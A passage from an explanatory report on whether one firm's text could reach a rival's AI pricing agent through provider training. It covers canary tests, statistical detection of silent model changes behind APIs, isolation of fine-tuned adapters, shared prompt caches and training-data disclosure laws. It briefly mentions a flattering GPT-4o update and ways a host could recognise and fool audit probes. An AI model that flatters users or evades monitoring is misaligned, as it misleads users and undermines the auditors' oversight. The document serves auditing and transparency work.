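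### Proving use and proving non-use

If A's code ranks 40th out of a million, A has strong evidence that the provider trained on its text or on something derived from it. Only one string has to survive the provider's sampling and filtering, and A doesn't need to know the sampling rate or the filters. The result still wouldn't show that A's text had changed B's prices, because a model can learn a stock reference without learning anything about price wars.

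The opposite conclusion is out of reach. Let d be the chance that A's test detects a conversation that the provider has selected. If the conversations are independent, the chance of finding nothing after planting n of them is

$$(1-qd)^n$$

If A plants 3,000 codes and detects none, it can say with 95% confidence that qd is below about 0.1%, where q is the chance that the provider trains on a given conversation and d is the chance that A can detect a code from a conversation that was trained on. This doesn't put a limit on q alone, because d depends on processing that only the provider can see. If a filter removes every code, d is zero, and A would find nothing even if the provider trained on all of its conversations.

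Planting more canaries or using a more sensitive test doesn't solve this, because both can detect only the planted text, not everything else A's agent might pass on. Measuring the rest directly would require retraining the model without A's logs, ratings or any rewrites based on them, enough times to average out chance, and comparing how the resulting models set prices. Only the provider has the data for that. Outsiders can therefore use a positive test to show that a provider used A's text, but they have no feasible way to show that it didn't.

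## When the model behind an endpoint changes, and how outsiders can tell

Unlike canaries, dates might show that a provider left A's text out of training, because a model whose training ended before A wrote its sentence about price wars can't have learned from it. To use this argument, B has to know which weights answer its requests and when they last changed.

### The dates that matter

Write a for the day A's agent wrote the sentence, c for the date of the newest deployment data that went into B's model, and s for the day that model began answering B's requests. The sentence can have reached B through the provider's logs only if

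$$a \le c < s$$

Suppose A's agent wrote the sentence on 10 March and B's alias moved to a new model on 1 June. The channel was closed if the provider stopped collecting deployment data for that model on 28 February, but may have been open if it stopped on 30 April. Providers often publish a knowledge cut-off, but this only indicates how recent a model's general knowledge is, and post-training can use newer data.

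If an older model wrote training examples for the new one, the date c also has to cover any deployment data that shaped the older model.

B doesn't need to know c if it can show that its model was in service before 10 March and hasn't changed since. Outsiders have a better chance of finding s than c, because they can query the served model but can't see the provider's training records.

### What providers say about versions

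*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model developers on how well they document changes to the models they serve, using public documents and ordinary API responses. Out of 37 points, OpenAI got 23, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. All nine offered versioned model names, but only five documented a name customers could use to stay on a fixed snapshot, and only two publicly listed which snapshot each alias currently pointed to.

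B can't tell whether a model is fixed just by looking for a date in its name, because providers use different naming conventions. OpenAI puts a date in the names of its snapshots. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used names without dates for fixed snapshots too, while its convenience aliases "update over time". Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, has auto-updated aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the same name, deepseek-chat, in 19 months.

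Retirement dates depend on where a customer buys the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The later date could help B stay on weights older than A's text.

Release notes are of limited use. Eight of the nine developers publish them, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and two flag changes relevant to safety.

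Model changes are harder to track in chat products than in APIs. Of the seven developers that offered both, none disclosed which dated snapshot was behind the chatbot, and only Mistral included chatbot updates in its release notes for developers. If B's manager asks a chatbot for pricing advice, she can't pin the model or find out exactly which one answered. OpenAI didn't announce its flattering GPT-4o update before releasing it to ChatGPT users.

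Even on the API, the model name in a response is only the provider's statement. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let outsiders check it against the weights, system prompt and filters in use. One person scored the developers, though a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores also measure only what developers make public, so a low score doesn't mean a developer changes its models more often.

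### Changes that involve no training

A model can start behaving differently although nobody has trained it further. The table lists some ways this happens.

| What changes | Effect on the answers | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model gets different standing instructions | xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts in three incidents in 2025 |
| Routing | A different model or server answers | Groq, a hosting company, sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones |
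| Numerical precision | Storing each weight in fewer bits, called quantisation, slightly shifts the probabilities | Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves gpt-oss-120b; Groq doesn't |
| Safety filter | Separate software blocks some requests or answers | Microsoft's Azure applies a default filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't use |
| Serving bug | Faulty software or settings degrade the answers | Anthropic had several such bugs in 2025 |

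Anthropic described its bugs in a September 2025 post-mortem of three recent issues. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites them as a case in which degraded answers went undetected for weeks, even though 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were going to misconfigured servers at the peak. If B's agent had set strange prices during those weeks, B might easily have blamed a new model.

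A provider might change which model answers some of B's requests without changing any weights. It could start sending B's harder questions to a newer model, which may have been trained on A's text, and leave the rest with the old one. For those harder questions, s is the day the routing changed, not the day the provider released the newer model.

A safety filter can also be a trained model. If the provider trained it on A's logs, updating it could change which answers reach B's agent even if the main model stayed the same. B would also have to work out when the filter changed.

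People can also misread a change in behaviour. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and reported that the newer one was much worse at recognising prime numbers and writing code that would run directly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. The original test used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" seemed to lose a skill that neither version had. The newer model also put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure.

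Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the two model versions in that dispute were openly different. B, however, has to find changes that nobody has announced.

### Comparing two samples of answers

A language model often answers the same question differently each time, so B can't learn much by comparing one answer from March with one from June. It needs a sample from each month and a test of whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

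$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here P and Q are the distributions of answers in March and June. y and y′ are two independent answers from March, and z and z′ are two from June. The kernel, k, measures how similar two answers are. If the model hasn't changed, answers from different months are on average as similar as answers from the same month, so the result is zero.

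Suppose B asks only for a price, and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. In March the model answers 95 euros half the time and 90 euros half the time. In June it answers 95 euros 80% of the time and 90 euros 20% of the time. Two March answers match with probability 0.5, two June answers with probability 0.68, and one from each month with probability 0.5. MMD² is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18.

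With real samples, chance alone produces some difference. B can measure this with a permutation test:

1. B computes MMD² from its stored March answers and its new June answers.
2. It shuffles the answers to each question between the two months at random and computes MMD² again.
3. It repeats the shuffle about 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

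For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test had a median power (the probability of catching a real change) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models.

They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that were serving four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with the original. Eleven of the 31 differed, some by as much as a different model would have. The test couldn't show whether the companies had quantised the model, changed the sampling settings or made a mistake. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and states that none of the audited companies saw the results before publication.

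In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of code and then tested it by asking it to continue Wikipedia articles. After one pass through the code, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on one subject can therefore change answers on another, which helps B detect new weights. But it also means that a shift in answers about coffee machines doesn't imply that the provider trained on text about coffee machines.

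### When the weights are public

B could avoid much of the uncertainty by running its agent on an open model. If it downloaded the weights before 10 March and runs them on its own computers, nothing A wrote after the download can have changed them. If B instead pays a company to host the model, it has to check that the company serves the published weights.

The rank-based uniformity test does this with one API request per prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose generating many answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the model. They give every answer a score based on how highly the local model ranked each of its tokens, and find where the hosted answer falls among the local ones:

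$$r=\frac{L+U\,E}{m}$$

L is the number of local answers that score lower than the hosted answer, E is the number that score the same, m is the total number of local answers, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the hosted answer scores higher than 97 of 100 local answers, r is 0.97. One such result means little, but over many prompts the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if both copies are the same, and a standard statistical test can show whether they bunch up.

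A dishonest host could make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from quantised copies. When a fifth of the answers came from the copies, the MMD test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag the original model by mistake. Classifiers trained to distinguish original models from quantised ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely helped either. One Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when quantised.

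B can't solve this by turning off the randomness and checking for identical answers. When Cai and colleagues tried that test with two models on 100 questions, the hosted answers never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this kind of partial substitution. It measures how surprising each hosted answer is to a local copy of the model:

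$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For the token at position t, s_t is its surprise (minus the logarithm of its probability), and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that position under the local model. An honest host may use a different temperature, the setting that controls randomness, which shifts the scores of all its answers together. So the test first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall. Then it counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with what 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would produce.

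The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared honest. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with its default settings. A small update to B's model could be similarly hard to notice.

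*API-TAIL* also reports that the MMD and rank-based tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in its main comparison. The tests did worse there than in their inventors' reports, partly because every test had to tolerate the same wide range of legitimate settings. An auditor who knows exactly how the host runs the model doesn't need to allow for such a wide range.

### When only the provider has the weights

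For a closed model, B has no trusted copy to compare with the endpoint. B can instead compare the endpoint's current answers with its past ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but this can only detect changes made after B began collecting answers.

Some tests compare a reseller with the developer's official API, so they assume the official API is genuine. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks about obscure facts with numerical answers, near the limit of what a model knows. It keeps the questions to which the official model repeatedly gives the same answer, even if it is wrong. In one experiment, four models repeated their own recorded answers 84–93% of the time, while other models matched them 44–79% of the time.

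The test allows for the model's own inconsistency. Suppose the official model disagrees with its earlier answers at most 15% of the time. A genuine endpoint answering 100 questions would then produce 22 or more disagreements less than 5% of the time, so the auditor would reject an endpoint that produced that many. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions that the researchers considered economically relevant and rejected none of 16 genuine controls. With only 16 controls, though, even a test that wrongly rejected 17% of genuine endpoints would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them.

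B could adapt this method by asking the official endpoint the same obscure questions in March and June. Fang and colleagues designed it to tolerate changes in system prompts and settings, so it would avoid some of the false leads in the table of changes above. But all 155 cases were swaps between different models. Light post-training might leave nearly all the obscure answers unchanged, and B would then wrongly conclude that the model had not changed.

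Log probabilities are much more sensitive. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and average the log probability of each candidate over many requests. Their measure of change is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

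where the two averages are the mean log probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens. On small open models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. Fine-tuning with a small adapter was harder to detect, because one step of it moved one model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

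Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

The OpenAI result is mildly reassuring for B, but the live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so a small update could have passed unnoticed. They also had only 6.9 years of OpenAI data in total across 19 endpoints. If changes occur independently, finding none rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year. The average across all providers was 0.86.

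Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues offers a test that needs only text. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a model normally picks the same token every time, but for these prompts tiny numerical differences make it alternate between the two. A slight change in the weights can break the tie, so that only one token appears.

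Suppose the old model splits evenly between two tokens on each of five such prompts, and B samples each prompt three times a day. If the model hasn't changed, the three answers to any one prompt will all match about a quarter of the time, and this will happen for all five prompts on the same day only about once in 1,000 days. If it happens every day for a week, the model has almost certainly changed.

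The researchers used this method to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days, in a period that included January 2026. They found lasting changes in eight. One coincided with an entry in Together AI's changelog. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for an old 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. An agent using the old name would have switched models without any change to its own code. The study covered inexpensive endpoints, so these figures may not apply to the large closed models that B might use. The method also fails when a provider hides a model's reasoning and the tester can't see the first token.

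B cares more about prices than about the letter "x", so it could monitor its agent's pricing decisions directly. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD test to an agent's choice of tools, using a kernel that counts two choices as similar only if they are identical and come from the same prompt template. With enough samples, this can detect any difference in how often the agent chooses each tool. B could do the same with a fixed set of imaginary markets, recording whether the agent raises, holds or cuts the price. This would reveal a change in pricing, but it would take many more tokens than a one-letter prompt.

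### False alarms from testing every day

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate seems strict until someone runs it daily. B would get about 3.7 false alarms a year from a model that never changed, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{365}\approx 97\%$$

B could divide its threshold by 365, but would then miss more real changes. It could also wait to see whether an alarm persists. In their text-only study, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after.

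*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, which let a monitor add up evidence over time and stop at any time. An e-value works like the balance of a betting account. B starts with one euro and bets each day that the model has changed, at odds that give no expected profit if it hasn't. If B raises an alarm only when the account reaches 100 euros, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole period, however often B checks.

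### Recognisable tests and restrictive terms

A provider could recognise many of these tests. Few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour, and a provider could answer such requests from an old copy of the model. It could do the same with published benchmark questions. Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by using prompts that resemble normal traffic, and Fang and colleagues by using questions the auditor can replace. Caching answers to fool testers would also be risky, because inconsistencies elsewhere could reveal it.

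A provider can make testing harder without intending to deceive anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for requests made through OpenRouter. This ended the log-probability study's cheapest way of monitoring the GPT-4.1 models there, though OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests.

Contracts can also limit outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking explicitly or have rules on competing products that could cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under such a rule, and according to news reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. Providers are much less likely to enforce these rules against a coffee-machine seller checking its own agent, but a company that audited many providers might need their permission.

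However, deliberate evasion probably isn't B's main problem. A provider that wants to train on deployment data can do so for its next announced model, so it doesn't need to secretly serve new weights under an old name.

### What a detected change leaves unknown

Suppose B's monitoring shows beyond doubt that its model changed on 1 June. If new weights caused the change, B now has a value for s. But a new system prompt or a different kind of processor could look the same to B, and the provider may not say what caused the change. For the log-probability study, researchers asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

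Even if the provider confirmed that it had installed new weights, B wouldn't know c. Training on A's logs, on other customers' chats or on practice problems written by a model could shift the log probabilities after the letter "x". The size of the shift might suggest how much the model had changed, but not which data it was trained on.

Finding no change is more useful to B. If the snapshot B uses was already in service on 1 March and frequent tests have found no change since, B has some evidence that A's sentence of 10 March never reached its agent. Log-probability monitoring could have provided similar support for the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, which relied on a dated GPT-4 snapshot staying fixed.

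A test that finds no change wouldn't prove that the model is the same. Tests cover only a few prompts, and a small adapter could change how a model sets prices while barely affecting its response to a one-letter prompt. A provider could also route B's pricing requests differently from its test requests. B would need the provider's cooperation to establish which weights produced a particular response, for example through hardware that attests to the model it is running.

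The evidence also lasts only until the provider retires the snapshot. B's next model will probably be newer than A's sentence, so the date of the switch will no longer rule anything out.

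## How customers' fine-tuned models are kept apart

When A fine-tunes a model, it asks the provider to train on A's data, which the business terms otherwise rule out. Six of the seven links from A to B are then open by A's own choice. Two things still separate the firms: B's agent shouldn't run on the resulting weights, and the provider shouldn't use A's training file for anything else.

### From an uploaded file to a working model

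Suppose A wants a model that prices coffee machines the way its best analyst does. On OpenAI's platform or Microsoft's Azure, fine-tuning goes roughly like this:

1. A uploads a file of example conversations. Each contains a morning's sales and rival prices, followed by the answer A would have wanted. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and suggests starting with 50.
2. The provider checks the file. On Azure, the job fails if Microsoft's automated checks find harmful content above a set severity.
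3. The provider trains a version of the chosen model on the examples, which takes minutes or hours.
4. The provider tests the result for harmful answers. Microsoft says its service logs only the verdict, deployable or not.
5. The fine-tune gets its own name, and A's agent puts that name in its requests.

OpenAI's guide also suggests collecting good answers from a larger model and using them as examples to train a smaller one. A could use its agent's old reasoning about price wars this way.

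### One base model, many adapters

Giving every customer a full copy of a large model would be expensive. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Azure instead uses low-rank adaptation, the method behind many of the subliminal-learning experiments. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ of the base model and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

B and A are the usual names for these matrices and don't refer to the two firms. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter has 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many. A thousand customers' adapters would take up about as much memory as eight copies of W₀.

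One server can then hold the base model and load whichever adapter a request needs. For an input x from customer i, it computes

$$y_i = W_0x_i + B_i(A_ix_i)$$

The first term uses the shared weights, W₀, and the second uses only that customer's adapter. When firm A fine-tunes, training changes only the two small matrices in its own adapter, not W₀. If the server also picks the right adapter every time, nothing in firm A's file enters the calculation for firm B.

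Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes such a system. For each customer, Google trains the adapter in a separate project and stores it in the customer's own storage bucket. When a request comes in, Google's software fetches the adapter, caches it, and sends it to the shared model along with the prompt. The shared model uses the adapter only for that request, and its own weights don't change. This was the design in July 2023, and Google warned that it could change.

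OpenAI and Amazon don't publish whether they use adapters or full copies. OpenAI's guide mentions a "full model checkpoint" after each pass through the data, but this could just mean a version that is ready to use. Microsoft's Azure overview mentions "multi-tenancy optimizations" in its managed fine-tuning service, meaning efficiencies from customers sharing infrastructure, but doesn't explain what the customers share.

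A full copy would protect B's model from A's training just as well, because the training would change only the copy. The choice between full copies and adapters matters more for mistakes, because adapters keep customers apart only if the provider looks up the right one for every request.

### What the four companies promise

| Service | Who can use the fine-tune | What happens to the training file | What else the company may train with it | Availability |
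|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only the customer | Kept until the customer deletes it | Nothing, unless the customer opts in | Closed to new customers; new jobs end on 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Azure | Only the customer | Kept in the customer's Azure resource until deleted | No generative foundation models without permission | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and four open models in May 2026; GPT-5 in private preview |
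| Amazon Bedrock | Accounts the customer authorises | Not stored after the job | Nothing | On offer in August 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Only the customer, under the 2023 design | Stays in the customer's storage, under the 2023 design | No AI models without permission | Included Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2026 |

Besides keeping other customers out of a customer's fine-tuned model, OpenAI promises not to use that model to train others, according to a copy of its privacy FAQ that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026. Without this second promise, OpenAI could have customer A's fine-tuned model write training examples for the next general model without using A's file.

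Providers word their promises about reusing customer data differently, and the differences matter most for safety classifiers. *Encryption of custom models*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, is the clearest. It states that AWS uses the data only to fine-tune the customer's model. Google Cloud promises not to train "any AI/ML models" on customer data without permission, which would include a classifier. Microsoft's promise about fine-tuning files covers only generative foundation models, and a classifier generally isn't one. But Microsoft also promises not to use customer data to improve its own or anyone else's products without permission, so training a classifier on A's file would be hard to defend there too.

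OpenAI's example job record includes a field called shared_with_openai, set to false, so A could presumably check whether its own jobs fall under the data-sharing opt-in.

Customers can get stronger separation by buying through a cloud company. Bedrock hosts models from several developers, and according to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer can't access. Microsoft likewise says that OpenAI doesn't receive Azure customers' prompts, outputs or training data, so if A fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on Azure, OpenAI never gets the file and can't train the next GPT on it. I find this more reassuring than a developer's promise not to look at data it already has. But outsiders still have to trust the cloud company, and Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models.

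Even on Bedrock, two customers who fine-tune the same developer's model in the same region probably have their files in one account, separated by permissions and encryption keys. According to an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*, the finished model files are stored in the "model provider" account, encrypted with the customer's key. AWS has one such account per developer in each region.

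### What they don't publish

The companies say more about which kinds of staff can see customer data than about how many people can. OpenAI limits access to business data to specialised contractors and to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. Google's 2023 design required staff to have a business reason for access. Google also promised to log each request, though customers couldn't use those logs until the service left preview. Microsoft explains in detail how its staff get approval to read conversations flagged for abuse. It's less clear who at any of the companies can open or copy an adapter itself.

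A reinforcement fine-tuning job also produces scored answers. The customer supplies prompts and its own grader, and according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform samples several answers to each prompt for the grader to score. If customer A supplied 1,000 prompts and the platform sampled eight answers to each in each of three passes, the job would produce 24,000 scored answers. A provider could train a reward model on this kind of data. OpenAI says it doesn't train on data from the fine-tuning endpoint and keeps that data until the customer deletes it, but it doesn't list the sampled answers or their scores separately.

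OpenAI also keeps evaluation results until the customer deletes them. It plans to shut down its Evals dashboard and API on 30 November 2026. In its notice, OpenAI directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo, but doesn't say what will happen to stored results.

### A request that reaches the wrong weights

The most direct failure would be a lookup error that sends B's request through A's adapter. B's agent would then run on weights trained on A's data, even though nobody had retrained B's model. Google's 2023 design caches adapters, and a cache that used the wrong identifier could return another customer's adapter. This could expose more than A's pricing style, since AWS warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat parts of its training data.

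Nobody seems to have documented this at a large provider, but two posts on OpenAI's developer forum report milder problems. *First API request after deploying a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model* describes new fine-tunes that often answered the first request like the base model and then behaved normally. *Inconsistent Fine-Tune Behavior* describes a GPT-4o fine-tune that showed its trained behaviour through one OpenAI API but not through another. Someone who tried to reproduce this saw long delays and, eventually, only fine-tuned answers. The posts are unconfirmed, and a request answered by the base model instead of the fine-tune doesn't expose anyone else's data. But they suggest that naming a fine-tune in a request may not guarantee that the fine-tune answers.

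The evidence of failed isolation is much stronger for another part of the serving system, the prompt cache. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token. Providers often save this intermediate work and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way, which makes the response faster. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether different users shared these caches in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent a prompt from one account, sent it again from another, and compared the second response time with that of a new prompt. If the repeated prompt was consistently faster, the accounts shared a cache.

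Timing tests showed that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared prompt caches between users. Someone could use this to learn whether another customer had recently sent a prompt with a particular opening. The leak involves no training, and it affects how quickly the model answers rather than what it answers, so A couldn't use it to change B's prices. Still, customers had little reason to suspect the sharing until somebody measured it. Providers can make more specific promises about caches. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* now states that Gemini's cache is isolated by project and lasts at most 24 hours. Outsiders could check the isolation with the same kind of timing test.

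### Testing a fine-tune from another account

A canary can test adapter isolation in a similar way. A tester opens two accounts under unrelated organisations. In the first, she fine-tunes a model to answer a question about an invented coffee grinder with a random twelve-digit code, and checks that the model returns it. She then asks the same question from the second account, using both the base model and a fine-tune that was not trained on the code. If either model returns the code, isolation has almost certainly failed, because even 10,000 different guesses would have only a one-in-100-million chance of including the code.

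Suppose she sends 10,000 requests from the second account and never sees the code. If errors are independent, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of those requests reached her first account's adapter. But a misrouted request could reach any customer's adapter. If the server held 1,000 adapters and errors picked among them at random, her result would be compatible with almost 30% of requests being misrouted.

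She can do much better by asking the first fine-tune for its own code. An answer from another customer's adapter, or from the bare base model, would almost certainly lack it. If all 10,000 answers contain the code, the 0.03% limit applies to every kind of misrouting from that account. If the code is missing from an answer, though, she can't tell where the request went, and the fine-tune might just have got the code wrong. Routing bugs also tend to come in bursts, for example after a software update, so a clean result from one week is weak evidence about the next.

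She could also prompt each new base model for the code, to check whether the provider had reused her training file. If no model produced it, that would be weak evidence that the file had not been reused, for the same reasons as with any canary. It would not show whether the file had helped to train a classifier or a reward model, or whether an employee had copied it.

### Two firms behind one account

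A and B can share a fine-tuned model even if the provider keeps its customers' models separate. Suppose both firms buy their pricing agents from the same software vendor, which fine-tunes one model on the logs of all the shops it serves. The provider's customer is the vendor, so the fine-tuned model belongs exclusively to the vendor, as promised. Reasoning about price wars from A's agent could then reach B's agent within days, without passing through any of the provider's own models.

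This may be the easiest training-mediated channel to create by accident. It needs only hundreds of examples, all about pricing, so A's text isn't diluted among billions of others. B would have to ask the vendor about it, because the provider's policies don't determine what the vendor may do with its shops' logs. Bedrock customers can also share custom models with other accounts, so two separate accounts may use the same fine-tuned model.

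### When the old base model retires

A fine-tuned model inherits whatever its base model learned, which can help B for a while. If B fine-tuned the GPT-4.1 snapshot dated 14 April 2025 on its own sales, and OpenAI left that snapshot unchanged, nothing A's agent wrote in 2026 could have affected the base weights.

B could lose this advantage by following OpenAI's suggestion to build its training file from a newer model's answers. Anything that model had learned from A could then enter B's fine-tune through those answers. A hidden trait might not transfer well between such different models, but explicit advice against undercutting rivals would.

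OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tune based on it. B can't move its adapter to another model, because the adapter is a set of corrections to one particular W₀. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. B won't be able to restore the old behaviour by fine-tuning again, because existing customers can't create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January.

OpenAI had already scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, with their fine-tunes, for removal in October 2026. These customers didn't choose a newer base model for its training data, and they can't know what deployment data went into it. GPT-6 Luna could have been trained on consumer chats, including the one in which A's sales analyst asked whether 95 euros was too high. B's agent could then run on weights shaped partly by A's text, even if the provider kept A's and B's fine-tunes apart the whole time.

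Some large customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep an old model running after its shutdown date. B could also fine-tune an open model, such as gpt-oss-20b or Llama 3.3 70B, and run it on its own computers. No provider could then force B to migrate, but its agent would miss later improvements while its rivals' agents moved to newer models.

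## What transparency laws make providers disclose

When B's old model is retired and B's agent has to move to a newer one, B can look for the two training-data summaries that the provider must publish, one under European Union law and one under California law. These summaries describe datasets and types of source, but neither law requires a provider to say whether it trained on a particular customer's text. Other laws deal with safety incidents, misleading promises and personal data.

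| Law | What a provider must disclose about training data | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Types of source, large public datasets, the main websites scraped, yes-or-no answers on user data | Everyone | When the model goes on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Type and provenance of the data, how the provider obtained and selected it, number of data points | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | On request |
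| EU AI Act, downstream documentation | Type and provenance of the data, how the provider curated it | Firms that build AI systems on the model | When a firm intends to use the model |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary on twelve topics | Everyone | Before a release or substantial change |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing specific | – | – |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Personal data about the person who asks | That person | Usually within a month |

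### Three audiences for the same training data

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind most agents. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the main provision, which requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform firms that build on the model, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for risks from the most advanced models, but they still need a public summary.

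From the documentation required by Annex XI, the authorities can learn how a provider obtained and selected its data and how many data points it used. Annex XII gives downstream firms much less, mainly the type and provenance of the data and how the provider curated it. B might qualify as a downstream firm if it built its own pricing agent, and so might a software vendor that sells one agent to many shops.

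The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to demonstrate compliance, combines both annexes in a Model Documentation Form. The form marks which answers are for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and which are for national authorities or downstream firms. The public doesn't receive it. The provenance entry uses broad categories, such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data, so B could learn from a completed form that the model trained on user data, but not whose. Not every provider uses the form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, note that xAI signed the Code's safety and security chapter but deliberately left out the transparency chapter.

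### Two yes-or-no questions about users

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format of the public summary. The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment. One of its aims is to help companies understand how providers have used their data, including whether a model was trained on data from a provider's own products.

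In the part on user data, the provider answers yes or no to two questions: whether it trained the model on interactions with "the AI model", such as prompts, and whether it used data from interactions with its other products. If the second answer is yes, the provider describes those products in general terms. It also ticks the types of media involved: text, image, video, audio or other. Customer data for fine-tuning a model "for specific purposes" falls outside this part, so a provider needn't mention A's fine-tuning file here.

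These seven tick boxes allow at most 128 different answers, for all of a provider's users together. The provider also reports how much text it used by choosing one of three ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. The range covers all sources combined, so a provider in the highest range could give the same answers whether it used 10 million or 100 billion tokens of users' chats.

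Write H for the claim that A's text entered the training set, and s for the published summary. By Bayes' rule, B's odds after reading the summary are

$$\frac{P(H \mid s)}{P(\text{not } H \mid s)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(s \mid H)}{P(s \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose B already knows that the provider trains on some users' chats. Adding A's text to those chats or removing it wouldn't change any answer in the summary, so the last fraction is 1 and B's odds stay the same.

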